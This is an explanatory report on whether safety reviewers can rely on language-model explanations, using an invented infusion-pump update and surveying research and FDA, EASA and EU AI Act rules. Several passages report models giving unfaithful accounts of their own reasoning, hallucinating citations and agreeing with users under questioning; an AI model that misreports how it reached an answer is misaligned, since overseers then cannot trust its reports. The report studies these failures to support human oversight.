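# When a reviewer can rely on a language model's explanation in safety-critical assessment

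## What the reviewer is given to judge

A safety assessment is a written judgement of whether a machine, a treatment or a change to either could hurt people, and whether the risk is low enough to accept. It contains a conclusion, the reasons for it and the evidence for those reasons. For medical devices, the international standard ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risks, choose and verify measures to control them, and keep revising the risk management file after the device has reached hospitals.

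Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft parts of these assessments. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Twenty-nine of them are about failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Another 14 are about assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many of the studies found that models quickly produce useful candidate hazards but also miss rare ones, repeat entries and leave assumptions unstated.

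So a qualified person still has to review the draft. But the draft includes an argument for its own conclusions, with reasons and references, and the reviewer has to decide how much to rely on that argument. That depends partly on how the model produced the text.

### How a model produces an assessment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of these single steps:

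P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model produces the conclusion, the reasons and the citations by this same process. Nothing in the process marks the reasons as a record of how the model reached the conclusion. If the model generates the word "acceptable" before the reasons, every token of the reasons depends on text that already contains the verdict.

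The process can also produce fluent but false text, commonly called hallucination. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that readers catch some hallucinations easily and others only with careful checking. Hallucinations can include references. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist.

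One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before the model answers. Typically, the software cuts a company's files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with each question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. This changes only x in the formula above, by making it longer.

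Retrieval is important in safety work because the decisive evidence is usually private, and a model cannot have learned the contents of an unpublished test report from public training data. Even so, Gangopadhyay and colleagues classed only 15 of their 90 papers as relying mainly on retrieval, against 38 that relied mainly on the wording of the prompt. The search can miss the relevant passage or fetch a superseded version of it, so Gangopadhyay and colleagues want it to return document identifiers and version numbers along with the text. Including a passage in the prompt also does not guarantee that it shaped the model's answer.

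Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes Claude models restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping paths that fail. OpenAI says its models' traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Later tokens depend partly on the trace, so it can improve the answer. Some models also add to the trace midway, for instance between document searches.

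The last part, meant for the reader, contains the conclusion, the rationale (the reasons the model gives the reader for its conclusion) and the citations.

### What reaches the reviewer

The reviewer normally sees that last part and can open the cited documents, if the company holds them. Anthropic, however, offers no setting that returns the raw trace. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer Claude models return no trace text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary only on request. Gemini models likewise return only the final output by default, with summaries as an option, according to Google's guide *Gemini thinking*.

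The developers who build a review tool choose these settings, so the safety engineer who uses it may not know which ones are in effect. A panel labeled "reasoning" probably shows one model's summary of another model's text. The summary may be good, but the reviewer doesn't have the original text to compare it with.

Full traces are available elsewhere. Modular, whose software runs models for other developers, documents a response field that contains the model's reasoning text. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user points out that the company's gpt-oss model also gives full access. A manufacturer that runs such a model can keep the whole trace on file. However, Atakishiyev and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether a trace, full or summarised, accurately describes what produced the answer.

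Summaries also leave out the passages that the search fetched but the model did not cite, and the searches that found nothing. The reviewer sees these only if the tool logs them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a fuller record for each candidate hazard, with the source evidence and its version, the rationale, the assumptions that need expert review, warnings about weak support, and the reviewer's decision with a short justification. An ordinary model answer lacks most of this information.

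### An invented example

This report uses one invented case as a test throughout. A manufacturer sells an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pump sounds an alarm when the measured flow drops below 90% of that rate. Nurses complain of false alarms, so the manufacturer lowers the threshold to 80% in a software update. The danger is undetected under-infusion, where the patient gets too little of the drug and nobody notices. For example, a pump set to 10 millilitres an hour but delivering only 8.5 would have set off the alarm before the update but no longer will.

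A safety engineer asks a language model whether the update raises this hazard, and gives it access to the company's files. The model answers "acceptable" and offers three reasons:

1. In bench tests, the pump with the new threshold still raised its alarm within the permitted time. The model cites the bench-test report.
2. The company has no record of an injury from a late low-flow alarm. The model cites the incident log.
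3. With fewer false alarms, nurses will respond faster to real ones. The model cites nothing.

This reads like competent work. A tired reviewer could sign it in two minutes.

The pump and its files are fictional, but real pumps have had similar faults. In April 2026 ICU Medical began recalling its Plum Solo pump because, under certain conditions, it might not warn the clinician about a breached dose limit before delivery started. Patients could have received too much or too little. The US FDA's recall entry, *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026), lists the cause as a software design change. MedTech Dive reported two serious injuries connected with a separate recall of older software on Ivenix pumps. One fault could shut down a pump running on battery power, and another could freeze its screen and interrupt treatment.

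### What it means to rely on the answer

To rely on a model's output is to act on it. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, a distinction that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, draw from their review of 22 experiments. The two can part company. An engineer may distrust the model and sign anyway because the release is due on Friday. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which leaves four possible outcomes. For the pump they look like this:

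| | The reviewer accepts "acceptable" | The reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | The update ships, safely | Engineers redo the analysis and nurses live with the false alarms for longer |
| **The answer is wrong** | Pumps under-deliver in silence | The reviewer has caught the error |

An experiment on a lower-stakes task shows how often each of these outcomes can occur. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. People who saw only the advice accepted right advice in 50.8% of all cases and rejected it in 24.2%. They accepted wrong advice in 14.1% and rejected it in 10.9%. Their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, was therefore about 56%.

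The reviewers made the correct decision about 62% of the time. Accepting all the advice unread would have given 75% accuracy, but a false acceptance rate of 100%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers are assessing the advice.

Whether the reviewer should accept an answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Let A be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and R the loss from rejecting a right one, and assume correct decisions have zero loss. If the reviewer thinks the answer is wrong with probability q, accepting it has the lower expected loss only when qA < (1 − q)R, which means q < R/(A + R). If accepting a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should accept only if the probability of error is below 1%.

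By the same calculation, the car buyers' errors caused an average loss of 0.141A + 0.242R per case, compared with 0.25A for accepting everything and 0.75R for rejecting everything. Their judgement beats both policies only if A is between about 2.2 and 3.6 times R. These were ordinary consumers pricing cars, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to safety engineers. Still, a reviewer with that record on pump software, where A might be hundreds of times R, would do less damage by ignoring the model.

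Studies differ on whether wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural India who judged advice from mock-up chatbots, and argue that wrong acceptance is worse in that setting. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the system has added nothing, whereas a worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to look things up, argues that rejecting right answers can do as much harm and that researchers have neglected this error.

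The harm done by rejecting a correct answer from the model depends largely on what happens instead. Wadhwa and colleagues have a sound fallback in mind, but the pump's old software may not be one. If false alarms are so frequent that nurses have begun to silence them, holding back a good update also harms patients. Whether the model judged the update acceptable matters even more. If it had correctly answered "not acceptable" and the engineer had overruled it, the faulty update would have gone to the wards. The asymmetry favours caution about the pump, which often but not always means being cautious about relying on the model.

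Real reviews are also more complicated than a table with four cells. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct. The engineer might accept the reason about the bench test, strike out the one about nurses and still sign the conclusion. If the engineer already thought the update was harmless, the agreement may be a coincidence, and the signature does not show whether the model's answer had any influence. For this reason, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice.

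### What the reviewer might ask

With the pump answer on the screen, a careful engineer could ask five different things about it.

- Is it true? This concerns the pump and the patients. The update is safe or unsafe whatever the model has generated about it, and a sound conclusion can sit on top of bad reasons.
- Do the sources say so? The engineer can open the bench-test report and check whether the alarm times are there, for this version of the software. The incident log may turn out to cover only some of the hospitals.
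- Did the model use them? The report might back the claim perfectly well while the model generated the claim from general patterns in its training and attached the report afterwards.
- Are these the reasons that moved it? Suppose the engineer's request happened to describe the update as minor. If that word tipped the answer, the three reasons are beside the point, however good they are. They would be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful, meaning accurate about what produced the output.
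- Would I notice if it were wrong? This one is about the reader. If the model could have produced three equally smooth reasons for a dangerous update, then the smoothness of these three is no help in telling the cases apart.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and some are harder for the engineer to answer. With the documents in hand, the engineer can check the sources in an afternoon. Finding out whether the update is safe may require a new bench test with the pump running at 85% of its set rate. To find out what influenced the model's answer, someone has to run the model again with the request or the documents changed, which the engineer can't do with only the finished answer.

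## Competing notions of a good explanation

Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make AI outputs understandable to people, disagree about what makes an explanation good. Five of their standards matter for safety review: plausibility, faithfulness, evidential support, simulatability and verifiability. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

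Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked the field to stop confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They describe a system in which a separate component learns to generate explanations from examples that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to be convincing, but nothing in its training makes them reflect what the rest of the system computed. In the worst case they imagine, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

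Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing the explanations with human ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects that the rating depends on the rater. Technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor notices flawed reasoning. Few people think plausibility is enough, but it's hard to do without. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools that detect fake reviews, participants described narrative explanations as coherent and human-like. They found highlighted words opaque and seemingly arbitrary, although the method that produced them has a better claim to faithfulness.

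Nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from experiments, such as deleting the part of the input that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the output changes. These experiments rest on assumptions, such as that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models break such assumptions. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also answer from its training even after the researcher deletes the decisive words. A bad test result may therefore reflect a problem with the test rather than an unfaithful explanation.

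Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs. That suits a reviewer, who needs to know which facts would have changed the verdict but doesn't need an account of every computation.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. The stated steps must be sound by the rules of logic, probability or law. They must be causally relevant, so an assertion doesn't count if swapping it for its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. They must also disclose all the relevant causes. The demand for soundness is questionable because, on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a model can give a faithful account of bad reasoning, which a reviewer would like to see.

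### Evidential support, simulatability and verifiability

An explanation has evidential support when the evidence backs each claim and the claims together back the conclusion, regardless of how the model produced them. A qualified reader can check this by reading the sources. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, puts great weight on such support, and counts references that a reader can follow and verify among the "true explanations". But evidence may support a narrower claim than it appears to. If the engineers ran the bench test only at 100 millilitres an hour, their report supports a claim about alarm times at that rate, but not during slow infusions. Good support also doesn't show that the model used the source, or that nobody left out contrary evidence.

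Simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to related cases. The usual test, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, asks people to guess the model's output from the input and the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use other language models as the observers and treat successful prediction as a sign of faithfulness. In one failure they report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma and chose to stay on course and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, though an observer who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course.

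Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give an invented example of a system that passes easily. A clinic scores patients with chest pain to decide who sees a cardiologist the same day:

score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

A clinic fast-tracks patients who score 2 or more. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. A high result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, raises the score to 2.5, so the patient is fast-tracked. Everyone in the clinic can work out what changing one fact will do. When a doctor asks the clinic's chatbot a similar question, it answers that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues would reserve the word "explainable" for systems that give users something stable to probe and correct. Simulatability lets people predict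 a model's answers, including its wrong ones, so the score could still lead to poor medical decisions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it is verifiable, meaning that it lets a person check the answer. The paper also argues that faithfulness has little to do with whether an explanation helps. For example, a system might report whether a maze has a way through. If it only answers "yes", the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds. This resembles problems in computer science whose solutions are very hard to find but quick to check.

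Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow checking and the team did not beat its better member. In the remaining three, the team beat both members, but it also did so without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enabled verification" after the results were published, so it supports their hypothesis without properly testing it.

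Some claims about the maze are harder to check. A route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them helps little, because the user still has to find the other two. The claim that an update is "acceptable" is closer to this second kind. A bench-test report can settle whether an alarm sounded in time, but the engineer also has to rule out every other way the update could hurt someone.

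### Three versions of the pump answer

Suppose the pump update is unsafe, and the model gives one of three explanations for accepting it. The table shows how each would do.

| | The incident log is empty, and this drove the verdict | The bench test was passed, but the word "minor" in the request drove the verdict | Nurses will respond faster, with no source and no role in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
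| **Plausible** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Faithful** | Yes | No | No |
| **Supported** | Not the conclusion | Yes, on alarm timing | No |
| **Simulatable** | Yes | No | No |
| **Verifiable** | The reader can find the flaw | Yes, on alarm timing | No |

In the incident log example, the model gives a faithful account of a wrong answer. It treats an empty log as proof of safety and gives this as its reason. But the update hasn't shipped, so the log covers only pumps with the old threshold. Because the account is faithful, the engineer can see the mistake and predict that the model will accept the next update on the same grounds.

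The bench-test explanation is true and well cited, but it played no part in producing the model's answer. Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this, in which researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a remembered approximate sum with some calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. Carrying digits is a valid justification for 95, but it was not the method the model used. In the pump case, the engineer can rely on what the report contains. The danger is that the model may also accept the next update, even if that update has failed its bench test.

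The reason about nurses is persuasive, unsupported and unfaithful. It is also flawed. If the pump runs at 85% of its set rate, the alarm no longer sounds, so nurses can't respond to it faster. A reader could easily miss this because the reason sounds like something an experienced colleague would say. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

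### Can a model explain itself?

Sarkar holds that language models cannot explain their own answers. The model generates an explanation by the same token-by-token process as the answer. A real account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or internal activations behind the answer, and Sarkar argues that the model can't consult these. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't help. Sarkar proposes calling such statements "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain. The lawyers who cited invented cases had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

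The argument about access goes too far. Most language models are transformers, and a transformer generating a later token draws on internal values computed at earlier positions as well as on the words, so some information about how the answer arose could carry over into the explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. If self-knowledge adds nothing, the swap should not affect observers' predictions. In all five model families, the swap made their predictions worse. Observers eliminated 30 to 36% of their prediction errors with the models' own explanations, against 28 to 33% with the substitutes. The advantage held even for the Gemma models, which produce no reasoning trace that could have helped.

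The models seem to have some knowledge of themselves, but an outsider's sensible guess would have provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Sarkar and Mayne are also discussing slightly different things. Sarkar is right that a model's explanation is not a readout of its mechanism, and Mayne and colleagues show that it can still contain information about what the answer depended on. Similarly, a doctor can report that the patient's age decided the diagnosis without knowing which neurons fired.

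Barez and colleagues think it is a mistake to present chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that models generate before an answer, as a way of making a system interpretable. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and about a quarter presented it this way. The share was 38% among medical papers and 63% among those on autonomous vehicles. One of their reasons is that a transformer does many things in parallel, while the text describes a single sequence of steps, so the text is bound to leave things out.

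Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace that leaves things out is incomplete, which isn't the same as unfaithful. Many of the traces that failed one popular test passed others; for some models, more than half did. This is a fair point about the tests, but the distinction matters little to a safety reviewer if the omitted factor would have changed the verdict.

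The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chain-of-thought for communication but to stop treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model works. They also discuss the view that a model may need the written steps to solve hard problems, in which case those steps are part of the computation. They conclude from this that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

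Herrewijnen and colleagues ask instead whether an explanation is "actionable", meaning that it helps people make better decisions and act on them. They would have a model set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor, who treats the text as an argument to assess. Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are in tension, because if the doctor is judging an argument on its merits, it shouldn't matter whether the argument describes what happened inside the model.

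### Human experts confabulate too

Some people would argue that human experts can't explain themselves either, so if hospitals accept their explanations, a model shouldn't be held to a higher standard. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people give plausible reasons for their choices that don't match what influenced them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, adds experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice and people gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

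The psychology is sound, but the argument rests on the assumption that safety work relies on experts' accounts of their own thinking. It mostly relies on engineers recording measurements, a colleague checking the analysis, and somebody signing off. These arrangements make sense because individual judgement is unreliable. The question is which of them would also work for a model.

An engineer who signs a careless assessment can lose a job or a licence, and so has a reason to check first and to admit doubt. This professional accountability doesn't improve anyone's introspection, but it does discourage carelessness. A language model faces no such penalty, so the person who signs its draft takes on full responsibility for it, and can meet that responsibility only with enough time and knowledge to check the work.

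A track record could also justify relying on a model, and a model's might even be better than a person's. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by expected performance, which means deferring to whichever party is more likely to be right. Past results can establish this without any explanation. A manufacturer could run a model on hundreds of old updates in a day, far more than any engineer reviews in years. But serious errors are rare, and showing with 95% confidence that the probability of error is below 1%, the limit in the earlier example, takes 299 relevant cases without a mistake, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the count should probably start again. Companies that use the same model also share its blind spots, whereas human reviewers at different companies are less likely to miss the same thing.

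Cross-examination is harder to compare between a colleague and a model. A colleague who is asked "what would change your mind?" gives an answer that others will remember next month. A model tends to agree with its user, as Herrewijnen et al. note, so a pointed question may only produce agreement. This makes questioning a model a poor substitute for questioning a person. But an engineer can give the model the same file again with one fact altered, and repeat this a hundred times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones. This can't be done with a colleague, and it can reveal more than questioning either the person or the model.

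If a language model's explanations are as good as a human's, a reviewer has about as much reason to trust them as a memo from a clever stranger with no reputation at stake. The reviewer would read such a memo with interest and then check it.

### When a reviewer needs faithfulness

Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and then work out a justification. The justification doesn't describe how they got there, but it is adequate if others can check it. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid even if its author first guessed the theorem.

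Safety conclusions are rarely proofs, though. The engineer can confirm all three reasons for the pump update and still not know whether it is acceptable, because someone has to weigh the harm to patients who will go without an alarm against the benefit of nurses no longer ignoring alarms. No document in the company's files contains that weighting. If the engineer works through the trade-off independently, the model's text has only prompted their thinking, and its faithfulness hardly matters. An engineer who defers to the model's judgement is instead treating its verdict as evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on how the verdict was produced.

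Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let E be the evidence the engineer has checked and V the model's verdict of "acceptable". Then

P(safe | V, E) / P(unsafe | V, E) = P(safe | E) / P(unsafe | E) × P(V | safe, E) / P(V | unsafe, E)

The last fraction shows how much the verdict should change the mind of someone who has already seen the evidence. If the evidence settles the matter, the engineer can ignore the fraction. In a judgement call, the fraction may measure all that the model contributes. If the model accepted the update because of the word "minor", it would have done so whether or not the update was safe. The fraction is then 1, and the verdict adds nothing to the evidence, however good the three reasons are. A long track record on similar cases could reveal this problem. Without one, the engineer needs a faithful account of what caused the model's verdict.

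The need grows when people apply the conclusion to new cases. Suppose the manufacturer, pleased with the pump assessment, uses the model to screen the next forty alarm changes, believing that it looks for a passed bench test. If that belief is wrong, checking the first assessment more carefully won't help. Simulatability is the relevant standard here, and the evidence on it is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations they tested were useful on average, but 5 to 15% of them, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. The researchers warn that such an average may not be enough where safety requires worst-case guarantees.

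Faithfulness also matters when people have to repair a system that has failed. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the reasoning trace shows no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the trace will look for a fault in detection, when the fault is in classification.

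## What regulators and assurance practice ask for

Regulators seldom use words such as "faithful" or "simulatable", but their rules favour some kinds of explanation over others. The best-developed rules cover AI in aviation and software that advises clinicians, rather than language models that help engineers write safety assessments. They are still useful here because regulators had to settle a similar question: what must a professional know before acting on a computer's advice?

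### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for the exclusion, and software has to meet all of them:

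1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

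Under the fourth condition, the explanation partly replaces regulation. If a doctor can check the recommendation, FDA leaves the checking to the doctor. If the doctor can't, the company may still be able to sell the software as a device, but FDA may first ask for evidence that it is safe and effective.

The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a three-week-old version. It isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the fourth condition in other ways, but it specifies what a reviewer needs. The table lists the main items and what each would mean if a manufacturer applied the same standard to the infusion-pump assessment.

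| FDA recommends that the developer supply | In the pump assessment |
|---|---|
| The intended use, user and patient population | The pump models, drugs and patients that "acceptable" covers |
| The inputs the software needs and their required quality | The files the model received, with their versions |
| A plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | The model's record on past alarm changes whose outcome the company knows |
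| Facts about the individual case, including missing or unexpected data | The lack of any incident data for the 80% threshold, and any flow rates missing from the bench test |

The model's three reasons contain almost none of this. Their two references would provide some of it if they had dates or version numbers, as FDA recommends for sources such as clinical guidelines.

FDA gives the example of software that ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The doctor should get the full study reports, an explanation of how the developers chose the studies, and a brief summary of each study's strength, such as the number of patients and whether there was a comparison group. FDA expects this "regardless of the complexity of the software" and even if the software is proprietary. It also warns against overload, so the facts that matter most to the decision should come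 first and the rest should be available on request.

Most of these recommendations concern supporting evidence that the reader can verify, but one comes closer to faithfulness. The FDA wants the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to this patient, for instance by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline. A conventional program can display the same rule that it ran, so its explanation can be both checkable and faithful. A language model can generate an identical display even when something else determined its recommendation. In that case, the doctor can still check whether the patient meets the criteria, but can't tell from the display how the software will treat the next patient.

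FDA's treatment of sources may be a bigger obstacle for language models. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. An example is software that uses clinical guidelines to propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for a doctor to revise. But the same software stays under FDA's oversight if it uses information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A language model that answers from its training, with no guideline in the prompt, would seem to be using such information, even if its answer is sensible.

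### Time and automation bias

The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, for a doctor to consider, can be exempt from device requirements, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours can't, even if it uses the same inputs.

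*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that FDA previously discussed this limit under the third condition and has now moved it to the fourth. The move makes sense because the problem is the lack of time to check. But FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", so developers have to guess where the line falls between 24 hours and, say, a month.

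FDA's other concern is automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, as when an engineer signs off the unsafe pump update. It can also lead to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when an engineer never asks about slow infusions because the model didn't mention them. Citations give some protection against errors of commission, because the engineer can open the report, but almost none against errors of omission, because there is no citation for a hazard that the model left out.

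FDA says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, and cites a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions. A safety engineer normally has days to assess the pump, so the assessment is not time-critical in FDA's sense. But if the draft arrives on the afternoon the release is due, the engineer may have as little time to check it as a doctor has in an emergency.

The fourth condition also has a weakness, because it depends on what the developer intends the software to do. FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test with users whether their design meets the condition. Software could therefore qualify by giving doctors everything they need for a review, even if few of them do one.

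### Different explanations for pilots and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) March 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. EASA divides explainability into two kinds because users differ so much in the detail and timing they need.

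Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need details of how the system works internally. EASA wants these explanations to establish causal relationships between the model's inputs and outputs, identify the limits of what the model can do, and reveal bias in the model or its data. Operational explainability is for flight crew and air traffic controllers, who need to understand what the system has done and anticipate what it will do next.

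An investigator needs faithfulness above all, because one who accepts a convincing but false account of a crash will recommend the wrong repair, as in the earlier example of the self-driving car. A pilot needs simulatability. The explanation can leave out the mechanism if it helps the pilot tell when the system is about to give bad advice.

EASA also lists "building trust for the end user" among the purposes of operational explanations. This aim is doubtful because a plausible explanation of bad advice also builds trust. In a later paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

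The engineer who reviews the pump update has something in common with both groups. Like a pilot, the engineer uses the tool and sees what its designers chose to display. But the work is closer to a certifier's, because the engineer must decide whether a product is safe for thousands of people. A short summary of the model's reasoning may be too little for someone who has to sign the assessment, even if it is enough for using the tool smoothly.

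EASA also rules out some uses of machine learning, even with good explanations. In aviation, equipment has an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could cause. In the 2024 paper, EASA says it will at first exclude machine-learning components from the two most demanding levels for aircraft equipment, because some methods for showing compliance at those levels don't exist yet. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it accepts only low-criticality uses.

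### Where the aviation rules stand

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

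A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says EASA planned to issue this proposal in 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as a future step.

EASA is also revising its technical guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the framework to more kinds of AI and to systems that operate with a remote human supervisor or none. The 2024 issue left language models for later. According to an unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new draft covers them under strict limits on criticality and still separates operational from development explainability.

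### Verify the output or qualify the tool

The part of EASA's approach closest to the pump case covers tools that organisations use in their own safety work. AVweb describes one such tool, Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements and was a finalist in a competition that EASA ran in September. In its conference paper, EASA says that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

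Under this principle, a company can justify using a model's output in either of two ways, and an explanation helps mainly with the first. An explanation that cites the right page of the right report can save hours of verification. But checking the bench-test report verifies only one of the model's reasons, and to verify the conclusion "fully", a reviewer would have to redo much of the hazard analysis.

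The company can instead test the tool, in which case the quality of its explanations hardly matters. It would need the kind of track record described earlier, with hundreds of relevant cases and no mistakes. Unless the company has qualified the tool, EASA's principle doesn't allow an engineer to just read the explanation, check a reference or two and sign, though many companies will be tempted to work this way.

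### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in many industries. Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

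Verifiability is probably the closest of the five standards to what these articles require, because an overseer can't sensibly override a bad output without some way of recognising it. Neither article requires providers to give a complete causal account of each answer.

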